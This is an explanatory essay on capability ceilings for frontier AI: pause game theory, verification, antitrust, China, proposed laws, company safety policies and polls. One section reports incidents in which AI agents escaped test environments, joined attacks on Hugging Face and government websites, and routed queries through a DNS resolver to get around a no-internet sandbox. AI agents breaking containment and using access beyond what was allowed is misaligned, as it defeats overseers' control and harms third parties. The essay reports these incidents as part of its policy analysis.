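Other safety work does need stronger models. Researchers cannot observe how a model behaves at a level of capability nobody has reached, and developers learned some of the most important facts about AI only when they reached a new level. Reasoning models arrived only in September 2024, and much of today's monitoring consists of reading their chains of thought. If the world had stopped at GPT-4, researchers would have had far less of this reasoning to read. If Pachocki is right, even a proper theory of how models behave may require more powerful AI.

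These arguments favour a limit of moderate length. Research would probably be most productive in the first months, because researchers have a backlog of known problems, and less productive later, as more of the remaining questions concern models that haven't been built. Nobody knows how quickly the returns would fall.

A ceiling also doesn't ensure that companies use the time well. Someone who was designing the next pretraining run is more likely to move to reinforcement learning than to safety research, unless the agreement requires otherwise. In 2027, Lorica plans to watch how much of the work of developing new models AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. If AI's share of the work keeps rising during a ceiling and monitoring does not improve, people are wasting the time.

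### Lower risk, later risk or higher risk

Suppose that passing a certain level of ability carries a 10% risk of disaster today. Let s be the share of this risk that people remove by using the time well, and let j be the proportion by which a faster jump afterwards increases what is left. The risk after the limit is then

10% × (1 − s) × (1 + j)

If safety work removes a fifth of the risk, the limit lowers the overall risk as long as the jump adds less than a quarter to what remains. The risk falls from 10% to 8.8% if the jump adds a tenth, but rises to 12% if it adds half. If people do nothing with the time and there is no jump, the risk is still 10%, only later. That delay has some value because everyone lives longer before a possible disaster, but patients also wait longer for the cures.

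A temporary limit is most likely to lower the risk if it starts constraining developers soon, if people have work ready that mainly needs time, and if the parties either restrict chips and research too or raise the limit in small steps. It is most likely to raise the risk if it covers only pretraining for several years and then ends on a fixed date. Chips and methods would accumulate in the meantime. Companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, as Lorica notes, and less careful developers might use the time to catch up.

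If the two-year limit in the example simply expired, it would mostly postpone the risk and might well increase it, because the year of delay it had gained could be lost within a few months. If the limit were instead raised in small steps after the two years, with each step dependent on better monitoring, it would probably lower the risk, but developers would remain under some limit for about four years.

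## Should a developer accept a ceiling if its rivals do not?

The two-year example assumed that every developer obeys the limit. A real company has to decide what to do without being sure that the others will. It can promise to stop at the ceiling whatever they do, to stop if they do too, or to support a law that makes everyone stop. These promises can sound alike in a press release, but a company could keep the last one while training the most capable model in the world.

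### Two games

Suppose two equally advanced developers each choose whether to hold at a ceiling or advance past it, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers below measure how good the result is for the developer making the choice, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about.

| | Rival holds | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| First game: hold | 3 | 0 |
| First game: advance | 4 | 1 |
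| Second game: hold | 4 | 0 |
| Second game: advance | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds. In the first game, holding is worth 3p on average, and advancing is worth

4p + 1 × (1 − p) = 3p + 1

Advancing is better by 1, whatever p is. Both developers can work this out, so both advance and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because a developer certain that its rival would hold would still do better by advancing.

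In the second game, holding is worth 4p and advancing is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so holding is at least as good once the rival is at least 50% likely to hold. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story in which hunters catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, and any of them may run off after a hare. Trust matters a great deal in this game, because two companies that would both prefer to hold will still race if each thinks the other is only 40% likely to hold.

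### How a race becomes a stag hunt

The first game can become the second if both developers grow more afraid of AI above the ceiling. If the winner of the race would probably lose control of its own model, winning is worth less and a shared stop is worth more, so winning is now worth 3 and a shared stop 4. But both developers have to believe this. If only one does, the other still faces a prisoner's dilemma and will advance. The frightened developer can foresee that, so it advances too, because it would get 1 by advancing and 0 by stopping alone.

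Penalties can also change the game, and their effect depends on who faces them. Suppose the expected penalty for advancing is 2, for example a 50% chance of being caught and losing 4. If the penalty applies only to a developer who breaks a pact that its rival is keeping, advancing alone in the first game is worth 2 instead of 4. Holding is then better once the rival is at least 50% likely to hold, just as in the stag hunt. If a law imposes the same penalty on anyone who advances, advancing is worth 1 less than holding whatever the rival does. A law with a large enough expected penalty can therefore work even between companies that do not trust each other.

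Verification helps because it lets a rival respond to cheating. Suppose a developer cheats and is discovered a tenth of the way through the period, and its rival then advances too. The cheat gets 4 for a tenth of the time and 1 for the rest, an average of 1.3, much less than the 3 it would have got by holding. The developer who held gets 0 for a tenth of the time and then 1, an average of 0.9, only slightly less than the 1 it would have got by racing from the start. With these numbers, a developer who is ready to resume advancing if its rival cheats should hold even if it thinks the rival is only about 6% likely to hold.

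That result assumes that a short head start doesn't matter much. If a few weeks of recursive self-improvement could put a cheater permanently ahead, the others would discover the cheating too late to catch up. So an agreement is much easier to keep if the parties set the ceiling well below the level of capability where this becomes possible.

### What stopping has cost so far

OpenAI has stopped some of its most advanced work twice in 2026. In July, thousands of its agents broke out of a test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Its new monitoring system added about 20%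 to the computing cost of the work it covered.

The second halt followed an escape on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) describes an agent that was working on an information-search task without internet access. The agent found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, and one of its safety leads said the company would not run them at all until it had hardened its systems further. OpenAI promised to confirm that it had closed the gap, and to attack its own defences again, before resuming.

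OpenAI therefore stopped because its containment had failed, not because it had decided that its models were too capable, and its release condition was also about containment. It has given no figure for the "real competitive cost" that Altman and Brockman mention, and a halt also saves money if it prevents another accident. Some earlier escapes had led to attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia, so even a company that cared only about profit might have stopped.

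Anthropic did not seem to be pausing at the time of the first halt. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two weeks later the company disclosed that, after two incidents reported in late July, it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The two companies may well have been pausing at about the same time while the public thought only one of them was. In a stag hunt, a company that pauses in secret gives its rival no reason to pause.

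Anthropic was much more open in announcing that it had delayed pretraining from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to make it harder for thieves to copy the model's weights and to improve alignment. Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to areas such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

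Outsiders disagree with Amodei about how much the delay slows Anthropic. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues during it. He thinks his model understates the effect a little. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. This suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic's published loss curve includes an unreleased model from November. Another commenter replies that if the pause were a sham, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

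Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter, which cites Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as Amodei announced several things at once. But the two companies have now shown that a leading developer can stop part of its work for a few weeks and remain one, though neither has tried stopping for as long as a year.

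### The case for stopping alone

A company is responsible for what it builds, whatever its competitors build. If its next model is likely to escape human control, a rival's recklessness does not make that model safer. This is the best argument for stopping alone, and it is strongest when the danger is near. Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) likens Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver ought to stop. Over six generations of models, the wait would add up to 84 days.

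Stopping might also set an example. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which responsible practices spread because they attract good people. He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices such as publishing risk reports. It is less clear that it would work for giving up the lead, because when the leader stops, a rival gains more by continuing than by stopping too.

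The main argument against stopping alone is that someone worse will build advanced AI first. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. On those numbers, if Anthropic stopped, the chance of disaster would rise from 20% to 40%.

The arithmetic is right, but the staff of every other company could do the same calculation in their own company's favor, and they can't all be working for the safest developer. The argument also depends on the rival's odds staying at 60% after the leader stops. If a rival with nobody close behind it took more care, and its odds rose above 80%, stopping would be the better choice. But the rival might instead hurry to make the most of its chance.

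A company that is three months ahead can pause for up to three months before anyone overtakes it. A leading company can sensibly promise such a pause on its own, and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is roughly of this kind. But no American company has a long enough lead to hold a ceiling alone for the several years that Lifland thinks are needed.

### Stopping if others stop

A conditional promise avoids most of the disadvantage of stopping alone, because a company that makes it can continue if the others refuse. The promise can also help before anyone stops. In a stag hunt, each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a believable promise from one makes it safer for the other to stop at the ceiling.

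An open letter can help in the same way. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of 28 July 2026 from AI company employees about slowing automated AI development, had 1,134 signatories, according to Constantin. It did not bind any company, but it showed each company's leaders that many of their competitors' employees shared the worry.

A conditional promise is weak because a developer can easily make it while believing that the condition will never be met. Adding rivals to the condition makes the promise safer for a developer that does not want to stop. If a developer will stop only when five others do, and each is independently 90% likely to stop, the chance that all five stop is 59%. A serious promise would name the rivals, specify what evidence would show that they had stopped, and set a date by which the developer would follow.

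Competition law is another obstacle. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output, and a pact not to train better models looks much like one.

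Good motives may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court replied that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition was harmful.

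Antitrust law still allows some cooperation. Many industries have common safety standards, and companies are generally free to lobby together for a law. Any company may also decide by itself to stop. A private agreement between rivals on what level to stop at, and for how long, is legally risky. Governments can allow such agreements. In 2020 the American government used the Defense Production Act to give medical suppliers a defence against antitrust claims while they coordinated during the pandemic. A similar defence for AI developers would let them agree on a ceiling, with officials present to make sure that they did not also agree on prices.

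### Checking that a rival has stopped

No developer should stay under a ceiling for long if it has only its rivals' word that they are doing the same. At a minimum, each developer would have to disclose the purpose and planned computing power of every large training run before it started, then publish the finished model's test scores. Outsiders could compare these reports with the models the company later released. They would catch careless mistakes and some lies, but they would miss a model that the company kept for internal use.

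Catching an undeclared training run requires people inside the company. Amodei considers giving evaluators access much like an employee's to be the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and has since begun working with such evaluators. An evaluator who can read the training schedule and talk to engineers would notice a big undeclared run fairly quickly. But rivals will rely on her only if she can report what she finds without the company's permission and the company cannot replace her with someone more agreeable.

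Inspectors also have to know which buildings to visit, so someone must track the chips. Governments could require chipmakers to record each sale, and owners to report where their chips are and when they move them. Training a frontier model in secret would then require hiding tens of thousands of chips and their power supply.

Finding the chips does not show what they are used for, because companies use the same kinds of chips to train models and to serve customers. Pretraining is easier to recognise because many thousands of chips have to exchange data almost constantly. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because it consists largely of a model producing answers, which looks much like serving customers from the outside. Verification is therefore likely to work best for a limit on pretraining, but such a limit might leave about half of progress unaffected.

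Lifland and his colleagues would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. An inspector would then have to check how a company divides its chips between research and customers, which is difficult, but would not have to judge whether a model is safe. He thinks any scheme that blocks models for being too risky would inevitably involve contested judgments, because the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped.

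### China and open-weight models

Amodei's first reason for not stopping is that authoritarian states must not build the technology before democracies do. He says American companies' lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the lead is nine months and every American developer stops today, Chinese developers working at full speed will catch up in nine months and then pull ahead. From then on, an American ceiling would no longer limit the most capable AI in the world.

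Open-weight models make a ceiling harder to enforce. If a Chinese company releases the weights of a model above the ceiling, anyone can copy it, including people in countries that have accepted the limit. Inspectors then have no single operator to visit, and nobody can recall the copies. A government could still forbid its own large companies to use the model, but it could hardly stop a hobbyist or a criminal. An agreement has to prevent the release itself, so it must cover every country where someone could train such a model.

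One reply is that followers' progress depends partly on the leaders. Followers learn from them, for instance through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, so they would have less to copy if the leaders stopped. Dearnaley's impression is that American companies have recently made distillation harder and that Chinese developers are falling behind as a result. The United States can also limit the supply of chips. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills for this purpose (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), and both think the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

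That is a good answer for a limit of a few months but not for a long one. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, and concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race.

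The pause in this plan risks using up some of the United States' lead, which is also its bargaining power. But a government that refuses to slow down at all will struggle to persuade another that it wants a mutual limit. Chinese leaders face the same choice. If they mainly want to win, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and will not keep to a limit without penalties. If they are more afraid of losing control of AI than of coming second, they are in a stag hunt, and American talk of an unavoidable race gives them a reason to advance. Outsiders cannot be sure which situation applies. The two governments have at least taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, and any agreement would need such a channel.

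### Limits in law

Of the three promises, only a law can make it better for every company in a country to hold at the ceiling at once. A law also solves the problem with competition law, since companies that obey a statute have not formed a cartel. But a company gives up almost nothing by supporting a law that has not passed, because it can keep calling for legislation while advancing at full speed. Legislators may also pass something much weaker than a ceiling, or nothing.

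The proposals differ in what they would restrict:

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Main restriction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers under US law | Bans superintelligence and its "precursors", pauses other advanced development | Introduced in Congress, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers under US law | Lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
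| Draft international agreement | Countries that join, led by the US and China | Caps training, restricts research, tracks chips | Proposal by a research institute |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a ceiling. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system that has one of a list of "precursor" traits. The list is meant to stop developers before they reach superintelligence, and with it, a regulator would not have to measure general intelligence. But each trait has to be one that dangerous systems have and ordinary ones lack. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November 2026, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, that the bill would cover models people already use. Greg Casar, one of the bill's two sponsors, has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

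The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government impose a speed limit, put government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. The news site Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the bill has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in the middle of 2028, more than a year after OpenAI might reach a log-perplexity of 0.70 at its recent pace. The bill could still matter a great deal later, but companies would have to rely on voluntary limits until then.

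Neither bill could bind a developer in China. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty that would. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, which is a thousandth of the cap Aguirre proposed and perhaps a twentieth of the number used to train GPT-4. They would also monitor smaller runs, restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, and keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in monitored facilities.

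Those two numbers are consistent. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the cap, so small groups of chips can go unwatched. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would reach it in about seven hours, so it would need continuous monitoring rather than monthly inspections. The ban on some research is needed because better methods would let developers do more with each permitted operation. It is also the hardest part to enforce, since research can be done on a whiteboard.

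The draft treaty's limit is meant to last only until AI development can proceed without these dangers. It is the only one of the three that directly addresses the China objection. The institute accepts that the political will for it does not yet exist. The treaty would require the United States and China to open their data centres to each other, which even friendlier governments would find hard to agree on.

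Some people distrust any limit that the leading companies support. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests. The suspicion is fair in general, given what audits cost a newcomer, and Anthropic has recently sold shares to the public and has rivals to keep out.

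The plan's details fit the charge less well. Amodei would let the government block his own company's models, let states pass stricter rules, and keep companies liable for harm even when they comply. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. Häggström and Lifland, who have no AI products to protect, complain that he asks for too little.

Even so, a rule can be too weak to protect the public and still be expensive enough to hurt a small competitor. Legislators can reduce that danger by applying the rules only to developers near the frontier, refusing to exempt models that the leaders have already trained, and writing the thresholds themselves. Sacks's charge is a good reason to take these steps but a weak reason to have no limit, because the companies that would be regulated are also the ones that would gain most from having no rules.

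## How should policymakers and the public read such statements?

By the morning after Altman and Brockman published their post, one reader had taken it to propose a cap on AI and another to propose no limit. A third reading is that the post was a move against OpenAI's competitors. All three have some support in the text.

### Three readings of OpenAI's post

In the opening paragraph, Altman and Brockman say that their core belief is a reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes". They add that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control. Someone who read only those two sentences would reasonably conclude that OpenAI wants AI to stop becoming more capable at some point.

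Downes, who found no limits in the post, can cite the same opening paragraph, where the two executives also call their belief "the reason to keep building AI". The limits are to be "evolving", and Altman himself has called the proposal "a high-level idea". Landymore thinks the whole thing belongs in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, because the man worrying that AI is moving too fast runs one of the companies advancing it.

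The third reading rests on a sentence that Constantin quotes: "This is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make." The post came out hours after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI and Anthropic had been arguing over human control for weeks. Mowshowitz thinks that when the press reports "top AI executives" attacking Anthropic on this subject, it is largely repeating OpenAI's position. But a company's wish to bind its rivals is weak evidence of its motive. A company that sincerely wanted to stop would also want its rivals to stop, because a race is a prisoner's dilemma.

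Mowshowitz also complains that AI companies are "mumbling applause light terms". Yudkowsky coined the phrase "applause light" in 2007 for sentences that invite applause without telling anyone anything. He suggested testing a sentence by reversing it to see whether anybody would say the opposite. Very few people would say "People must lose control of the future", so the title of OpenAI's post carries little information. The post's claim that even perfectly aligned AI may need a limit is more informative, because plenty of people would defend the reverse, and Amodei writes as though he were one of them. The post therefore takes a side in a real dispute, though it leaves out nearly everything a regulator would need.

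### Four kinds of statement

Readers can avoid some of this confusion by asking what kind of statement they have in front of them.

An aspiration describes a result that the speaker would welcome or dread. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of superintelligence "1000x smarter" than they are (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). He may well be right, but the remark doesn't commit Meta to any limit, and nobody has defined a scale for measuring "1000x smarter."

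Someone who makes a proposal asks other people to do something and doesn't have to act until they respond. OpenAI's two principles and the Statement on Superintelligence are both proposals.

In a conditional promise, a company says what it will do itself if something happens. OpenAI promised in its April 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The charter suggests a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI, and so far OpenAI has kept competing.

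An enforceable duty is one that somebody else can make the company perform. It usually comes from a statute or a contract, but a public promise can also create one. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and in 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. Facebook settled by accepting a binding order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. This route works best for specific promises, because courts tend to dismiss vague ones as "puffery" that no sensible person would rely on. A company would therefore run some legal risk if it promised to stop training at a stated score and then carried on, but very little if it broke a promise to keep people in control.

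In OpenAI's *Our principles*, Altman expects periods when the company will need to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He does not say what would start such a period. He also says the principles may change, and promises to be open about when, how and why. That promise is useful, but it doesn't restrict what OpenAI can change.

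### Why "rather never" sets no stopping point

The remark about never building superintelligence only ranks that outcome above building it and losing control, though it sounds like the firmest commitment in the post. Developers can't choose between those two outcomes, because nobody knows beforehand which models people will be able to control. They can only choose between stopping and continuing with some chance, q, of losing control.

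Suppose a company values never building superintelligence at 0, building it with control at 100, and building it without control at −100. It can sign OpenAI's sentence honestly, since 0 is more than −100. It will nevertheless prefer to continue as long as

(1 − q) × 100 − q × 100 > 0

which holds for any q below 50%. A second company values losing control at −10,000. It can sign the same sentence, and it will stop once q passes about 1%. The sentence fits a company that would accept almost even odds of disaster as well as one that would accept almost none.

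Mountaineers have a similar problem. Nearly all of them would rather never reach a summit than die on it, but they climb anyway. To get home safely, they set a turnaround time, such as 2 p.m., when they will descend wherever they are. They agree on it in the morning because a tired climber 100 metres from the top tends to find a reason to continue. The turnaround time only helps if they keep to it. On Everest in May 1996, two guides continued past 2 p.m., and both died in the storm that followed. Altman and Brockman have stated a similar preference and proposed that the industry agree on turnaround times, but they have not named one for OpenAI.

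### Questions to ask

Eight questions bring out most of what a statement about limits leaves open:

1. What does the limit cover?
2. At what level does it apply?
3. Does it apply to training, internal use or release?
4. Whom does it bind?
5. How long does it last?
6. Who checks?
7. What happens after a breach?
8. What happens if others refuse?

| | OpenAI's post | Amodei's essay | Statement on Superintelligence | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
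|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI's lead over people | How soon a new model may help build the next | Superintelligence | Superintelligence and "precursor" traits; pauses other advanced AI |
| Level | Not stated | No level; a wait of 60–90 days proposed, 14 adopted | Superintelligence, with no test for it | Roughly, matching people across a broad range of tasks |
| Stage | Not stated | Internal use | Development | Development |
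| Binds | Every frontier developer, if they agree | Anthropic now; American frontier developers under a future law | Everyone, if governments act | Developers under US law, if passed |
| Lasts | Until safeguards are "sufficient" at each threshold | A set number of days for each model | Until scientists broadly agree and the public is strongly in favour | Ban permanent; pause until a regulator sets rules |
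| Checked by | Not stated | Outside evaluators inside the companies | Not stated | Federal regulator |
| After a breach | Not stated | Nothing stated for Anthropic's own wait; a law could block models | Not stated | Legal penalties |
| If others refuse | Not stated | Anthropic keeps its own wait | Not stated | Foreign developers carry on |

The Statement leaves nearly as much unspecified as OpenAI's post, but its signatories have better reasons. They wrote one sentence that both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice could sign, and most of them could not stop an AI company. OpenAI could supply several of the missing details now, at least for itself, by naming the score at which it would stop and the outsider who would check.

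In the post, Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed people. OpenAI's leaders wrote in their 2023 note on superintelligence that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Three and a half years later, there is still no such mechanism.

The questions help readers judge how much they would have to take on trust, not whether a policy is wise. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does best in the table, but its broad definition might also cover models that people already use.

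### The 2023 pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023, does fairly well on these questions. Its signatories asked all AI labs to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The letter therefore specified which stage of development to pause, a minimum length, a rough capability level and what should happen if labs refused. It did not specify how to measure "more powerful" or who would verify the pause.

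The signatories also tried to hold OpenAI to its own words. A month earlier, the company had written that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced projects to agree to limit the growth of computing power. The signatories quoted this in the letter and said that point had arrived. OpenAI did not agree, and its statement did not oblige it to, since it had given no date.

Signatures on the letter were a poor guide to behaviour. Elon Musk signed it thirteen days after registering a new AI company, xAI, and was starting a competitor to GPT-4. Altman did not sign, but he told an audience in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. OpenAI was the letter's most obvious target, and for the moment it was doing something close to what the letter asked.

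Releases were also a poor guide to whether developers had paused training. Nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during the proposed six-month pause, which could have looked like compliance, but Google had announced in May that it was training Gemini. Outsiders can't distinguish a pause on training from ordinary development between two releases, so readers need to ask which stage of development a promise covers and who will inspect the developers' work.

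### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which the British and South Korean governments had organised. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. If safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

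On paper, this is stronger than anything in OpenAI's post, because named companies are making a promise about their own conduct, and it covers development as well as release. But each company sets its own thresholds, judges its own models against them, and faces no penalty for breaking the promise.

The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By March, twenty companies had joined the commitments, but METR counted twelve with published policies. Many signatories missed the deadline, which is among the easiest kinds of promise to check.

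Nobody has had the job of settling disputes about the harder promises. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and publishing details of its safety tests only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

### How companies revised their own policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, is the clearest example of a developer promising to stop unilaterally. The company said it would pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly.

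In October 2024 Anthropic added a wider exception under which it could lower its requirements if another developer passed or was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. *Time* reported that the company had dropped its central promise, and that it would now delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told the magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors continued.

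OpenAI's policy moved in a similar direction. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed OpenAI to continue developing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "high" or lower, so it would have to stop at the top level, "critical". The April 2025 revision still called for a halt at "critical" until OpenAI had worked out adequate safeguards. But OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

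Each exception is reasonable taken alone. Together they mean that one careless developer could release two careful ones from their promises.

The promises became looser as the models approached the thresholds, which gives cynics grounds for suspicion. The companies can answer that they wrote the early versions before anyone knew how to run such tests, and that a policy should be open to correction. Both points are probably true. Nine months after loosening its promise, Anthropic also chose to delay pretraining. A written policy is therefore an unreliable guide, since a company may act more or less cautiously than it suggests. But it gives outsiders something definite to compare with the next version, which is how they know these promises changed.

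### The White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with President Trump. They committed themselves to four layers of controls, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- internal controls during training and deployment, covering risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats;
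- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

None of this limits how capable a model can be. The first layer mentions capability only to have companies "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company could build a model far more capable than today's and keep every promise in the Accord, provided that it monitored the model carefully and the model did no unauthorized hacking.

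The Accord also has little force. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the text mentions no consequences for a breach, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The signatories say it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters the pact was only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

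The Accord is so far only a promise to have a process, but it would be a mistake to dismiss it entirely. It includes outside auditors and a board committee, which any ceiling would need and which OpenAI's post lacks. It would be a fair beginning if the signatories agreed on a level, gave the auditors power to publish and attached a penalty.

### The shifting meaning of "superintelligence"

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Politico described this as a rebranding "amid calls to rein in its development", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026).

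The new term covers exactly what American law already defined as AI, which is any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, adds that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute.

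Agencies have been inconsistent in using the term "Super Intelligence". Giella found that the Department of Energy had announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence", but half of them were for projects with "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, promised that Congress would not use "SI" either, except for a frontier model that has reached or is close to real superintelligence.

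Companies had already begun using "superintelligence" more broadly. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reports that Microsoft set up a team to pursue "humanist superintelligence", and that Meta renamed its research arm to emphasise superintelligence. So the word can now mean a hypothetical mind far beyond any person's, a company's current research programme, or every piece of AI software in the federal government.

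The definition of "superintelligence" matters most when someone proposes a ban. A "prohibition on superintelligence" could stop a few future training runs or, under the executive order's definition, outlaw mail-sorting software. An opponent can make a narrow proposal sound absurd by switching definitions, and a company can call an ordinary product superintelligent and then point out that nothing terrible has happened. Readers can avoid this confusion by replacing the word with the speaker's definition and rereading the sentence. If the speaker gives no definition, they have not yet proposed anything a regulator could enforce.

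### What polls show about banning or delaying superintelligence

Politicians who support limits often cite public opinion, and most published polls do favour caution. How much they favour it depends on the question.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | A law requiring developers to prove AI safe before release | 87% in favour |
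| Same poll | Same | Outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, April–May 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Whether to develop superhuman AI | 64% for waiting until it is proven safe and controllable, or for never |

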